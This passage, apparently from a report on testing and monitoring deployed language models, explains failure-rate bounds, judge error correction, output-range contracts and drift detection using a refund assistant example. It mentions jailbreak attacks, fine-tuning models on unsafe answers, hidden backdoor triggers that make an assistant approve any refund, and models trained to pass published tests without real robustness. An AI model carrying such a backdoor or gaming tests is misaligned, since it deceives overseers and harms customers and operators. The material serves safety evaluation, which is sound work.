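The experiment covered 159 requests, three attack methods, two models and two judges. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. However, the same judge scored both the small test and the large one, so the forecasts predict the judge's verdicts, including its mistakes. The measurements also showed that a ranking of attacks based on one attempt can be wrong. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the attack that did worse on the first attempt had overtaken its rival by the fifteenth.

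Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with another method, importance sampling. They change the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common, draw answers from this unsafe version, and then correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs access to the model's weights, so a provider could use it but a shop that rents its model could not.

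They then used it to check how much the chance of a harmful answer depends on a request's wording. Another language model wrote 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the model. For one request, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording. Estimates as small as 1 in 8 million are rough, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers much sooner. Repeating a fixed prompt, as Larsen did, therefore measures only part of the variation that will occur in a live service.

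A busy service receives many different messages, most of them only once. If message i has probability pᵢ of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure among n messages is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If a shop receives 10,000 messages a day, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a wrongful refund, it has a 9.5% chance of at least one such refund on any day and a 95% chance over 30 days, even if nobody retries a message.

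Often a few dangerous messages account for most of the risk, and a small test may contain none of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how dangerous the worst message in a much larger set will be. The researchers measure the failure probability of every test message, take the ten highest, and convert each probability p to −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that these scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of messages, so they fit a line and extend it to the larger set.

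The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they used a test of 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% did, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true value for a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specified harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than judging full answers but misses every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment with sampled answers gave similarly good forecasts.

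The method assumes that future messages will resemble the test messages and that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues suggest refitting the forecast continually on live traffic, which would help with gradual changes. But a forecast the shop fitted to January's messages does not account for a refund trick that first appears on a forum in June.

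## How to define an acceptable range of outputs

Testers of ordinary software usually know the right output before they run a test. The shop's assistant often has no single right output, because it can decline a refund in many acceptable ways or pass the case to a colleague. In output-range testing, the tester therefore states in advance what may vary between replies and what must not. OWASP treats validation against "specified acceptance criteria" as one of three strategies for testing an AI system's security, partly because it can reveal that someone has poisoned the model.

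For the refund assistant, the range could consist of rules for every output, maximum failure rates, limits on how much a new version may differ from the approved one, and relations that must hold between outputs. Most shops will need some of each, since they detect different failures.

### Rules that every output must obey

The shop might decide that the assistant must never refund more than £100 without a human's approval and never reveal another customer's data. The wording of a reply can vary as long as both rules hold.

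A program can check the refund rule from the payment records. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested customer-support and shopping agents this way, using a program that compared the records before and after each task and ignored what the agent wrote. The data rule is harder to check because a text search can find another customer's order number in a reply but would miss a disclosure such as "someone else at your address has already claimed this refund".

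When following a rule depends on the model rather than the payment code, as with many disclosures, tests can only show that breaches are rare.

### A ceiling on the failure rate

A ceiling limits how often a class of inputs may lead to a failure, for example "fewer than 1% of dishonest refund requests end in an unauthorised refund". The tester has to define which requests count as dishonest and what counts as one attempt, since someone who can keep retrying has a much higher than 1% chance of getting an unauthorised refund.

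If the assistant completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is roughly 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With a true failure rate of p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, and it is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests, where 299 clean runs support a claim of "below 1%" and 2,995 support "below 0.1%". Of the eight published test suites it examines, seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has only 2,100.

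The table shows how often assistants with different true failure rates would pass each test.

| True failure rate | Chance of 299 clean runs | Chance of 2,995 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 0.5% | 22% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 74% |

The 299-run test rarely passes an assistant that fails 1% of the time, but it also rejects many acceptable ones. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, would fail the test nearly four times out of five. Only an assistant with a failure rate far below the maximum would pass reliably.

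A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer. The exact binomial limit, also called the Clopper-Pearson limit, extends the same reasoning to k failures in n runs. The upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%. To support "below 1%", the shop needs 473 runs if it allows one failure and 628 if it allows two. With 1,950 runs and up to 12 failures allowed, the assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 81% of the time. The shop has to fix the number of runs and the number of allowed failures beforehand, or use a sequential test, which allows early stopping. If it adds runs after each failure until the result looks acceptable, a bad assistant gets extra chances to pass.

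A small test leaves considerable uncertainty about the true failure rate. If an assistant refuses 97 of 100 dishonest requests, its observed failure rate is 3%, but the exact 95% upper bound is 7.6%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the exact lower bound is zero when a test finds no failures. Such a test therefore can't distinguish an assistant that never fails from one that fails slightly less often than the test's upper bound.

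As Kaur notes, none of these figures bounds the failure rate in live traffic unless there is reason to think live messages resemble the test prompts.

### Repeated wordings and imperfect judges

The rule of three assumes independent runs, and testers often break that assumption by reusing their attacks. Suppose the shop's 300 clean runs came from 30 attack wordings, each tried ten times. The tester learns less from trying one wording ten times than from trying ten different wordings, because a wording that fails once will probably fail again.

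Kaur describes the usual correction, which divides the number of runs by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of runs per wording, and ρ measures how closely results from the same wording agree, from 0 (no more than results from different wordings) to 1 (always). With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 300 runs count as about 158 independent runs and the upper bound rises from 1% to 1.9%. If each wording either always works or never does, ρ is 1, the runs count as only 30, and the bound is about 10%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final figure. A test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, so the shop has to take a value from earlier tests or cautiously count each wording once.

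Kaur counts an adaptive attacker's whole campaign as one run. For example, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the previous reply, has made one attempt to break the system.

Counting prompts instead of responses can also make a published result hard to use. In its report on Claude 2, a model from 2023, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 harmful prompts had produced a bad response. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of harmful prompts that do so. But Anthropic had drawn five responses per prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

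A judge that misses failures weakens the result further. If it catches a share s of real failures and flags none in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes about 3/(n × s). For 299 runs with no flagged failures, the bound is about 1.1% if the judge catches 90% of failures and 5% if it catches 20%.

When the judge does flag some replies, the tester can correct the count with the Rogan-Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that act as judges. Written for failures, it is

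true failure rate ≈ (share flagged − w) / (s − w)

where w is the share of harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags. Suppose a judge with s = 90% and w = 2% flags 29 of 1,000 replies. The corrected failure rate is 0.009/0.88, or about 1.0%, so around 20 of the 29 flags were probably mistakes.

The tester has to estimate s and w from replies that people have also labelled, and low ceilings require very precise estimates. If w were 2.5% instead of 2%, the corrected rate in the example would drop to about 0.5%. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the tester needs about 200 human labels to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, however many replies the judge scores. A 10-point interval is far too wide to test a 1% ceiling. With very few labels, the formula can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports negative corrected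 rates in three of four cases where one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels.

The labelled replies must also resemble those in the test. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, used a panel of language models to judge replies to jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that on human-labelled examples the panel missed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of replies, even if all of them were safe. In the benchmark itself, the panel flagged only 18.65% of replies to attacks, so its error rates there must have been different. The paper warns against reading the absolute rates as precise estimates.

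When the maximum acceptable failure rate is near 1%, the shop will usually do better to count failures with a program that reads the payment records. If it needs a language model as judge, people can check every reply the model flags to remove false alarms. They can also check a sample of the other replies for failures that the model missed.

### Distance from an approved version

The shop often has no firm view on how many honest customers the assistant should pass to a human, but it would want to know if an update doubled the number. It can record an approved version's behaviour as a baseline and set how far later versions may depart from it. For example, the share of dishonest requests refused may fall by no more than one percentage point, and the share of valid refunds granted may fall by no more than two.

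Averages can hide changes that cancel out. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for weighing the costs and risks of deployed language models, propose a statistic that compares outcomes request by request:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request, and gₜ(x) is the type of outcome version t produces, such as an answer, a refusal, a transfer to a human or an authorised action. D is the share of requests whose outcome type differs between two consecutive versions. Suppose an update changes the outcomes of 40 requests in a set of 1,000, turning 20 refusals into refunds and 20 refunds into refusals. The refund rate stays the same, but D is 4%, and someone at the shop can read the 40 cases. Some of the changes may be improvements, so Abbas and colleagues treat a change as a reason for inspection, not as a failure in itself.

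The statistic D does not detect changes within an outcome type, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. If the new version authorises a refund of £90 where the old one authorised £9, the outcome type is still "authorised action" and D does not change. D also stays the same if both versions answer a question about returns but the new answer is wrong. The researchers therefore recommend scoring the correctness of the answers as well. The shop could also use narrower outcome types that include the amount refunded.

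A second problem is that outputs vary even when the model hasn't changed. If an unchanged assistant refuses a certain request 97% of the time, two independent replies will disagree in 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 5.8% of cases. The shop should therefore first measure how often the old version disagrees with itself, and pay attention to D only where it exceeds that rate.

An LLM judge may make more mistakes on the new version's replies than on the old version's, perhaps because the new replies are longer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting both scores with the same labelled data can then bias the comparison, so the shop needs fresh labels for the new version's replies.

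### Relations between outputs

A tester may not know whether a particular refund is right but still know that two requests deserve the same decision. For example, the assistant should treat "The kettle arrived broken, can I have my money back?" and "I'd like a refund, my kettle was damaged on delivery" the same way if the two customers' orders are alike. Testing such relations is called metamorphic testing. According to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a relation is a necessary condition for correctness, so a violation reveals a fault even when nobody can tell which output is wrong.

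*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent as perfectly invariant only if such a relation holds for every problem. The assistant's decisions vary even between identical requests, so the shop should instead run each wording many times and compare the refusal rates.

An assistant that refuses every refund satisfies every relation in which the decision must stay the same, so the shop also needs relations in which the decision must change. If the policy allows returns within 30 days and the tester moves an otherwise valid return from day 29 to day 31, the assistant should switch from granting the refund to refusing it.

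Relations are especially useful because a single one can produce any number of tests without human labels. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes a study that ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on three language models, all now old. On average 18% of the tests failed, and for some relations as many as 80% did. But when the researchers examined 937 of the failures by hand, only about 62% were genuine. In the others, the rewording had changed the meaning, or the two outputs differed in an acceptable way. Terragni suggests running such tests after every change to the model or prompt and watching for changes in the failure rate. This is sensible as long as the share of false alarms stays about the same.

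Comparing actions instead of wording avoids some of these false violations. In Gupta's experiment, agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, another old model, completed 96.9% of tasks with the original instructions and 88.1% with altered ones. The test had only 20 tasks, and the gap was 14 episodes out of 160. The altered instructions also included irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, so paraphrasing may have caused only part of the drop.

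### Contracts for model updates

The shop still has to decide what happens when a provider offers a new model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that companies write a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements for their own application. Tests cover each kind of risk separately, so that a better average can't hide a new security problem. A "compatibility gate" compares the results with the contract, and any violation blocks the update until someone has reviewed it. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, always follow the required format and commit no security violations.

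The researchers tried the approach on seven versions of Anthropic's Claude with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Code for database queries and logins stayed mostly stable between versions, while strictly formatted output changed more. Some versions added explanations when the prompt had asked for code only, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Several comparisons were between small and large models, which differ more than successive versions of one model would, so the trial doesn't show how much a typical update changes the output.

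One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suggest that Anthropic may have changed its servers without notice, but chance could also easily explain the result. If the model had a constant 10% chance of failing that test on each run, five runs without a failure followed by five with at least one would occur about 24% of the time.

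Chishti and colleagues say that they chose their thresholds by intuition and don't know how many runs a reliable decision needs. A binomial calculation gives part of the answer. On 25 runs, a gate that requires a pass rate above 95% would block a model with a true pass rate of 97% about 17% of the time. Finding zero security violations in ten prompts run five times each shows only that the violation rate is likely below 6%, even if all 50 runs are independent. A contract should therefore state the number of runs next to each threshold.

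### Who sets the range, and from what

Defining an acceptable range based on harm starts with identifying how much damage a failure does and who suffers it. Abbas and colleagues separate failures whose damage can defensibly be priced, such as a refund issued in error, from those whose damage can't, such as the disclosure of sensitive personal data. For the first kind, the expected cost per request is the probability of the failure times the cost of the damage. If a wrongful refund costs £50 and occurs in 0.1% of requests, it adds an average of 5p to the cost of each request, which the shop can compare with the price of an extra check. A severe failure has a maximum acceptable probability, and savings elsewhere can't justify exceeding it.

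They also warn that the operator should not set the limits alone, because it benefits from loose ones. A shop that counts only its own losses will overlook the three hours a customer spends correcting a mistake. The limits for severe failures should also hold for each affected group, since a good average may hide much worse results for customers who write in a less common language. To support "below 1%" separately in five languages, the shop needs five sets of 299 clean runs, or 1,495 in all.

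The potential harm also determines how much evidence the shop needs. Kaur considers a case where approving an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the system seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test. A clean result must then reduce the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, the test needs 915 clean runs. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it needs 92,097, which few companies could afford. For such rare failures, Kaur advises relying on other kinds of evidence. For the shop, that could be a check in the payment code.

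Laws tend to set rules rather than acceptable error rates. For example, consumer law may entitle a customer to a refund for faulty goods regardless of the shop's policy, so the acceptable range has to limit wrongful refusals as well as wrongful refunds.

Present behaviour is the easiest starting point, because the shop can measure it. The MLCommons benchmark combines measured behaviour with a fixed standard. A system earns the top grade only if at most 0.1% of its responses are violations, but the other grades depend on how it compares with a reference system. If the reference produced violations in 20% of its responses, a system with a rate of 10% would be graded "Very Good". Maple and colleagues compare systems with a reference partly because errors the judges make on every system then tend to cancel out. But the shop can't tell from a relative grade whether 10% is tolerable.

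### When the baseline is faulty

An acceptable range copied from the current model's outputs will include that model's faults. If the shop's assistant already gives refunds to anyone who claims to be a lawyer, an update that still does this will pass. The shop can reduce the problem by having people review the baseline before they approve it and by setting fixed limits on serious failures, regardless of how the old version behaved.

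Repeated updates make the problem worse because small permitted losses can add up. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this for diagnostic software, where each new version could be up to 5 percentage points worse on one measure if it improved on another. In their first simulation, each version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the losses alternating between the two. Every pair of updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each version only with the last approved one let both measures decline steadily.

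Always comparing with the original version did badly in another simulation. The software first improved and then alternated between better and worse versions, and the policy approved many of the worse ones because they still beat the original. Requiring each new version to be acceptable against every previously approved version limited the decline in both simulations. However, comparing only with the last version gave the best average performance in the second simulation, so the stricter policy can reduce average performance. The simulations also assumed that the patients stayed the same over time, whereas a shop's customers and attackers change. Still, the shop can easily keep the results of every approved version and require each new version to stay close to all of them.

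### When developers train on the test

A published test loses its value if developers train their models on it, because a model can learn to refuse the listed attacks without resisting similar ones. MLCommons therefore publishes its scoring rules and the judges' measured error rates but lets only authorised reviewers see the exact attacks and the judges' prompts. However, most outsiders then have to trust the result. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep the hidden tests, so that developers don't assess their own models.

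The shop can similarly publish its range and keep the test messages private, although it has to send them to the provider's endpoint to run the test. MLCommons tested only models with publicly available weights, partly to control who kept copies of its prompts. Abbas and colleagues recommend a fresh set of inputs at each update alongside the fixed one, and relations between outputs make fresh inputs easy to produce.

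A model may also learn to reject anything that looks like an attack. Three of the eight systems in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain words. Maple and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation, along with errors by the judges and models failing to understand the disguised requests. For the refund assistant, the range should include a minimum success rate for honest but oddly worded requests.

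### Failures that nobody listed

Testers can only write limits for failures they have thought of. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) gives an example from an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them, such as the agent treating items as in the basket when they were not.

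The language model acting as judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had categories only for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so it filed nearly all the notes about baskets and order confirmations under tone of voice. The check that could block a release responded only to crashes and a few fixed conditions, not to those scores. Zhang, Wang and Lei recommend adding the missing categories and letting their scores block a release. The test conversations included an unusually large share of difficult cases, so the check would probably miss a smaller share of defects in ordinary use.

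People who read conversations without a checklist can find kinds of failure that nobody anticipated, and the shop can then add a rule or ceiling for each. The rule of three applies here too. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how medical statisticians came to recommend upper limits for complications that have not yet occurred. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen live conversations and find no unlisted failure, the combined rate of such failures is probably below 1%, provided the reviewers would have recognised them. That condition is hard to meet, as when two people independently reviewed 80 of the coffee agent's conversations and one found defects in 15, the other in 9, and they agreed on only 8.

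## How to tell whether a changed model has left the acceptable range

Suppose the shop reruns its regression test every Monday and compares the assistant's refusal rate with the baseline. If the test has a false alarm rate of 5%, it will produce an average of about 2.6 false alarms in a year when nothing changes. If the weekly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. After a few wasted investigations, the staff may well start to ignore the alarms.

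### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

When testers add each week's results to the earlier ones, successive tests share most of their data, so the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly but keeps growing. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains that if a tester stops the first time a standard test crosses a fixed threshold, the chance of a false alarm can reach 100% given enough data.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) evaluated what Li describes as the industry-standard procedure, a 5% test on a rolling window, repeated at every new observation. On streams of scores that compared a model judge with human labels, the procedure raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

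One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the tests. To keep the yearly false alarm rate at or below 5% with 52 tests a year, each test may have a rate of only 0.096%. Each test then needs much stronger evidence and will miss more real changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show that such corrections are needlessly strict when the data accumulate, because they ignore the overlap between tests.

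A fixed limit on the measured difference, such as "alarm if the distance exceeds 0.2", can also cause false alarms because small samples differ by chance. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five common detectors on 30 days of census data with no drift. With 50 records per day, the population stability index, a comparison of histograms that banks often use, raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records per day, it raised 1.6 alarms on average.

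### Testing by betting

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a method that allows a tester to look at the results as often as they like. An imaginary bettor starts with £1 and bets that two versions of a model behave differently. Each round has four steps:

1. The tester sends the same prompt to the old version and the new one.
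2. A judge scores both answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.
3. The tester multiplies the bettor's wealth by (1 + f(old score) − f(new score)) / exp(ε), where ε is the tolerance.
4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, where α is the permitted false alarm rate, the test raises an alarm. Otherwise f learns from the new scores and the next round begins.

The function f is a small neural network that converts a score into a number between −½ and ½. It learns from earlier rounds which scores are more typical of the old version. Its limits keep the multiplier above zero, so one bad bet can't bankrupt the bettor. Dividing by exp(ε) reduces the return on every bet, so the bettor can profit only if the versions differ by enough to make up for the reduction.

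If the versions behave identically, f(old score) and f(new score) have the same average, because the tester fixed f before seeing the new scores. At zero tolerance, the average multiplier is then exactly 1, so the bet is fair. If the versions differ by no more than the tolerance, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1.

No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average. With α = 5%, the alarm sounds when the bettor's £1 stake has grown to £20. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, a bettor who stopped at £20 would finish with more than 0.05 × £20 = £1 on average, making a profit from a fair game. The shop can therefore check after every answer, stop early or extend the test, and the false alarm rate still won't exceed 5%. Statisticians call a wealth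 record with this property an e-process.

### What the tolerance does to the bet

In an idealised case, f(old score) exceeds f(new score) by exactly 0.1 on every prompt. At zero tolerance, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.1 with each prompt and passes £20, triggering the alarm, after 32 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.05, the multiplier drops to 1.1/exp(0.05) = 1.046, and the alarm is triggered after 67 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.1, the multiplier is 0.995, so the wealth shrinks and the alarm is never triggered.

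Real answers vary, so the bettor's wealth grows more slowly. Suppose an update lowers the refusal rate for dishonest requests from 97% to 90%, and the judge records only whether the assistant refused. If every request has the same chance of refusal, only the new version complies in 0.97 × 0.10 = 9.7% of requests, and only the old one complies in 0.03 × 0.90 = 2.7%. The best bet multiplies the wealth by 1.56 when only the new version complies and by 0.44 when only the old one does. At zero tolerance, the wealth then grows by about 2.1% per request, and the alarm comes after roughly 143 requests. A network that still has to learn this bet will need more requests.

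A tolerance of 0.03 subtracts more than the bettor gains, so most tests of this update would never raise an alarm, however long they ran. Yet by Richter and colleagues' definition, the distance between the two versions is close to 0.07 if f can use nearly its whole range. They argue that under mild assumptions the test eventually detects any change above the tolerance, but no network could satisfy those assumptions here. The limit on false alarms still holds, but a tolerance can hide changes more than twice its nominal size, so the shop should try it on simulated changes before relying on it.

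### How well the betting test worked

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) on 50,000 unsafe answers each to weaken their safety training. They saved ten checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive stages, and used a toxicity classifier to judge the outputs. With up to 2,000 prompts and zero tolerance, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original model in almost 80% of trials. It needed fewer prompts to detect more distant ones.

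When both sets of answers came from the same unmodified model with different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. But each model had only 24 trials, so a single false alarm amounts to 4.2%. In a further check on the weakened checkpoints, one checkpoint produced two false alarms in 24 trials (8%). A true rate of 5% would produce at least two about a third of the time. The researchers also repeated the classical Kolmogorov-Smirnov test as data accumulated. It raised two false alarms in 24 trials for two of the models, while the betting test raised one for one model and none for the others. These counts are too small to show which test raises fewer false alarms, so the proof remains the main support for the betting test.

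The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary language tasks and tested the resulting models at different tolerances. These ranged from 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and itself under different sampling settings, to 0.076, the distance between Llama 3 and an "uncensored" version tuned to refuse less. At the low end, the test flagged all five models in every trial, and it flagged them less often as the tolerance rose. One of the five, tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, became more toxic than the uncensored version. Someone choosing which models to test by their training descriptions could easily have skipped it, although the stereotype data may have contained offensive text.

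The estimated distances kept rising as the network received more data and had not levelled off when the prompts ran out. A tolerance of 0.0038 therefore does not correspond to a fixed amount of harm. The shop should estimate its tolerance with the same judge, similar prompts and about the same sample size as in the test.

### Control charts

Factories have used control charts to detect drift since the 1920s. The original chart, by Walter Shewhart, raises an alarm when a measurement falls outside fixed limits, so it detects large, sudden changes best. CUSUM (cumulative sum), which dates from 1954, adds up small deviations and raises an alarm when their total crosses a threshold.

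*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a version of CUSUM that multiplies a running figure after each result, much as a bettor's money is multiplied after each bet. To detect a rise in the failure rate from 3% to 10%, the shop would multiply the figure by 0.10/0.03 = 3.33 after each failure and by 0.90/0.97 = 0.93 after each success. Before each step, it would reset the figure to 1 if it had fallen below 1.

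CUSUM's reset is equivalent to giving the bettor free money after losses. Earlier losses are not carried forward, which helps when a change comes late. In the idealised case with a tolerance of 0.05, suppose that the first 200 prompts show no difference. Without the reset, the fees reduce the bettor's £1 to less than a hundredth of a penny. When the difference of 0.1 then appears, the alarm takes 287 more prompts instead of 67.

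With free money, however, the betting game is no longer fair, and the test will eventually raise a false alarm. As Ramdas (2026) explains in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, designers of control charts usually fix only the average run length, the mean time to a false alarm. A chart that raises a false alarm at the first check half the time, and otherwise after 2,000 checks, has an average run length of about 1,000. An e-detector, which combines betting tests started at different times, limits the chance of such early false alarms. If its average run length is set to at least b checks, the chance of a false alarm within the first t checks is at most t/b. With weekly checks and b = 1,040, the chance is at most 5% in the first year and 10% over two years.

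CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same average run length, but only if the tester knows how the scores are distributed before and after the change. The tester has to guess the distribution after the change and may guess wrong. Thresholds also may not carry over between models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) set CUSUM thresholds for answer quality on one model and found that they did not work on others.

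Li compared a betting test with Page-Hinkley, a chart closely related to CUSUM, on a slight change in a judge's leniency. Page-Hinkley's threshold, calibrated on 60 unchanged streams, kept false alarms to 8% on one dataset and 3% on the other, but it detected the change in only 8% and 40% of streams, respectively. The betting test detected it in 97% and 83%, with about 3% false alarms. The betting test is Li's own method, and other charts might have done better, but the comparison shows that a carefully calibrated chart can still miss most small changes.

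If the shop knows the date of an update, it can start a new betting test that day to avoid carrying old losses forward. But the 5% limit on false alarms applies to each test separately, so with twelve monthly updates, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be 46%. An e-detector or a control chart works better for unannounced changes.

### Changed, changed too much, or worse

The shop may want to know whether anything has changed, whether the change exceeds the tolerance, or whether the assistant has become worse. A test designed for one of these questions can give a misleading answer to another.

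A test with zero tolerance suits an auditor who has certified one version and wants to know whether the provider still serves it. The auditor only needs to send prompts, so the test also works on a commercial endpoint. But with enough data it will also detect trivial differences, such as a slightly warmer tone, if they affect the judge's scores. A tolerance filters out small differences but does not show whether a change made the model better or worse.

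The distance that Richter and colleagues use is symmetric, so improvements also raise alarms. In one experiment, they compared Llama 3 with Aya, a multilingual model, on translation. They set the tolerance to the difference made by adding worked examples to Llama 3's prompt. Aya scored higher, averaging 0.297 to Llama 3's 0.168, and in nearly every trial the test raised an alarm after only 100 samples. An update that made the shop's assistant much better at refusing dishonest requests could set off the same alarm as one that made it worse.

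Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test only whether the failure rate has risen. They calculate an upper limit for the old failure rate and a lower limit for the new one. The lower limit remains valid however often the tester checks it. The alarm sounds only when the new lower limit exceeds the old upper limit plus the tolerance. They tried this on a program that reads handwritten digits. Of the distortions they tested, only shifting the digits consistently raised an alarm, although the shift looks harmless to a person.

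This test tracks the average failure rate since monitoring began, so earlier good results can hide a recent decline. If the assistant fails 3% of the time for ten months and 10% in the eleventh, the average is only 3.6%, and a tolerance of one percentage point would trigger no alarm. The shop should therefore restart the test regularly and allow for the extra false alarms that restarting causes.

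The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that a new version is acceptable, since a test with few prompts will miss most changes. Before approving an update, the shop can use a non-inferiority test, which *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes. The test assumes that the new version is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise. Suppose both versions refuse 97 of 100 dishonest requests, and the shop tolerates a fall of at most one percentage point in the refusal rate. The data are still compatible with a fall of about four points, so the new version does not pass. If the two versions were equally good, the test would need about 3,600 requests per version to give the new one an 80% chance of passing.

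A sequential test can also end with a pass. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, to AI agents. In its example, a good agent completes at least 90% of tasks and a bad one at most 80%. The test has a 5% chance of rejecting an agent at 90% and a 10% chance of accepting one at 80%. An agent passes after 20 successes in a row or fails after five failures in a row, though mixed results require more runs. A test of fixed size needs about 109 runs.

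### Changes that these tests miss

Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed to find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. For example, if a retrained assistant approves any refund when the message contains an odd phrase, the test will detect this only if one of its prompts contains that phrase. A mild decline confined to one topic can also go unnoticed. In Li's simulations, the test never detected such a decline when it pooled all topics, although separate tests for each topic did.

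The test also needs a judge that measures the intended behaviour. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually detected the changes about as often as it did without the noise. They say nobody yet has a reliable way to score answers for behaviours such as deception. If a judge mistook politeness for refusal, the test would raise an alarm when a model only became more polite, and no statistical guarantee would reveal the error.

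The model that judges the answers can change too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions as essay markers and found that in every pair, one version marked more harshly than the other. If the shop scored the old assistant's answers in January and the new one's in June with an updated judge, it could mistake the judge's change for the assistant's. It can avoid much of this by keeping the old answers and having the current judge score both sets.

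For continuous monitoring, Li proposes having the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled answers at regular intervals. Changes in the assistant cannot affect those scores, so any shift must come from the judge. But the checks have to be frequent enough. With 50 labelled answers and one check per 20 items, the system wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge to the assistant. With 200 answers and one check per five items, it misattributed none on the same dataset.

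How to set tolerances for several behaviours at once is still an open question. Richter and colleagues' method allows one overall tolerance, but a single tolerance would treat a change in the disclosure of customer data the same as an equally large change in tone. As a stopgap, they suggest testing each behaviour separately with a Bonferroni correction. For five behaviours, this raises the alarm threshold from £20 to £100. In the idealised case with zero tolerance, reaching it takes 49 prompts instead of 32.

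## What retraining does to a model's security: controlled experiments

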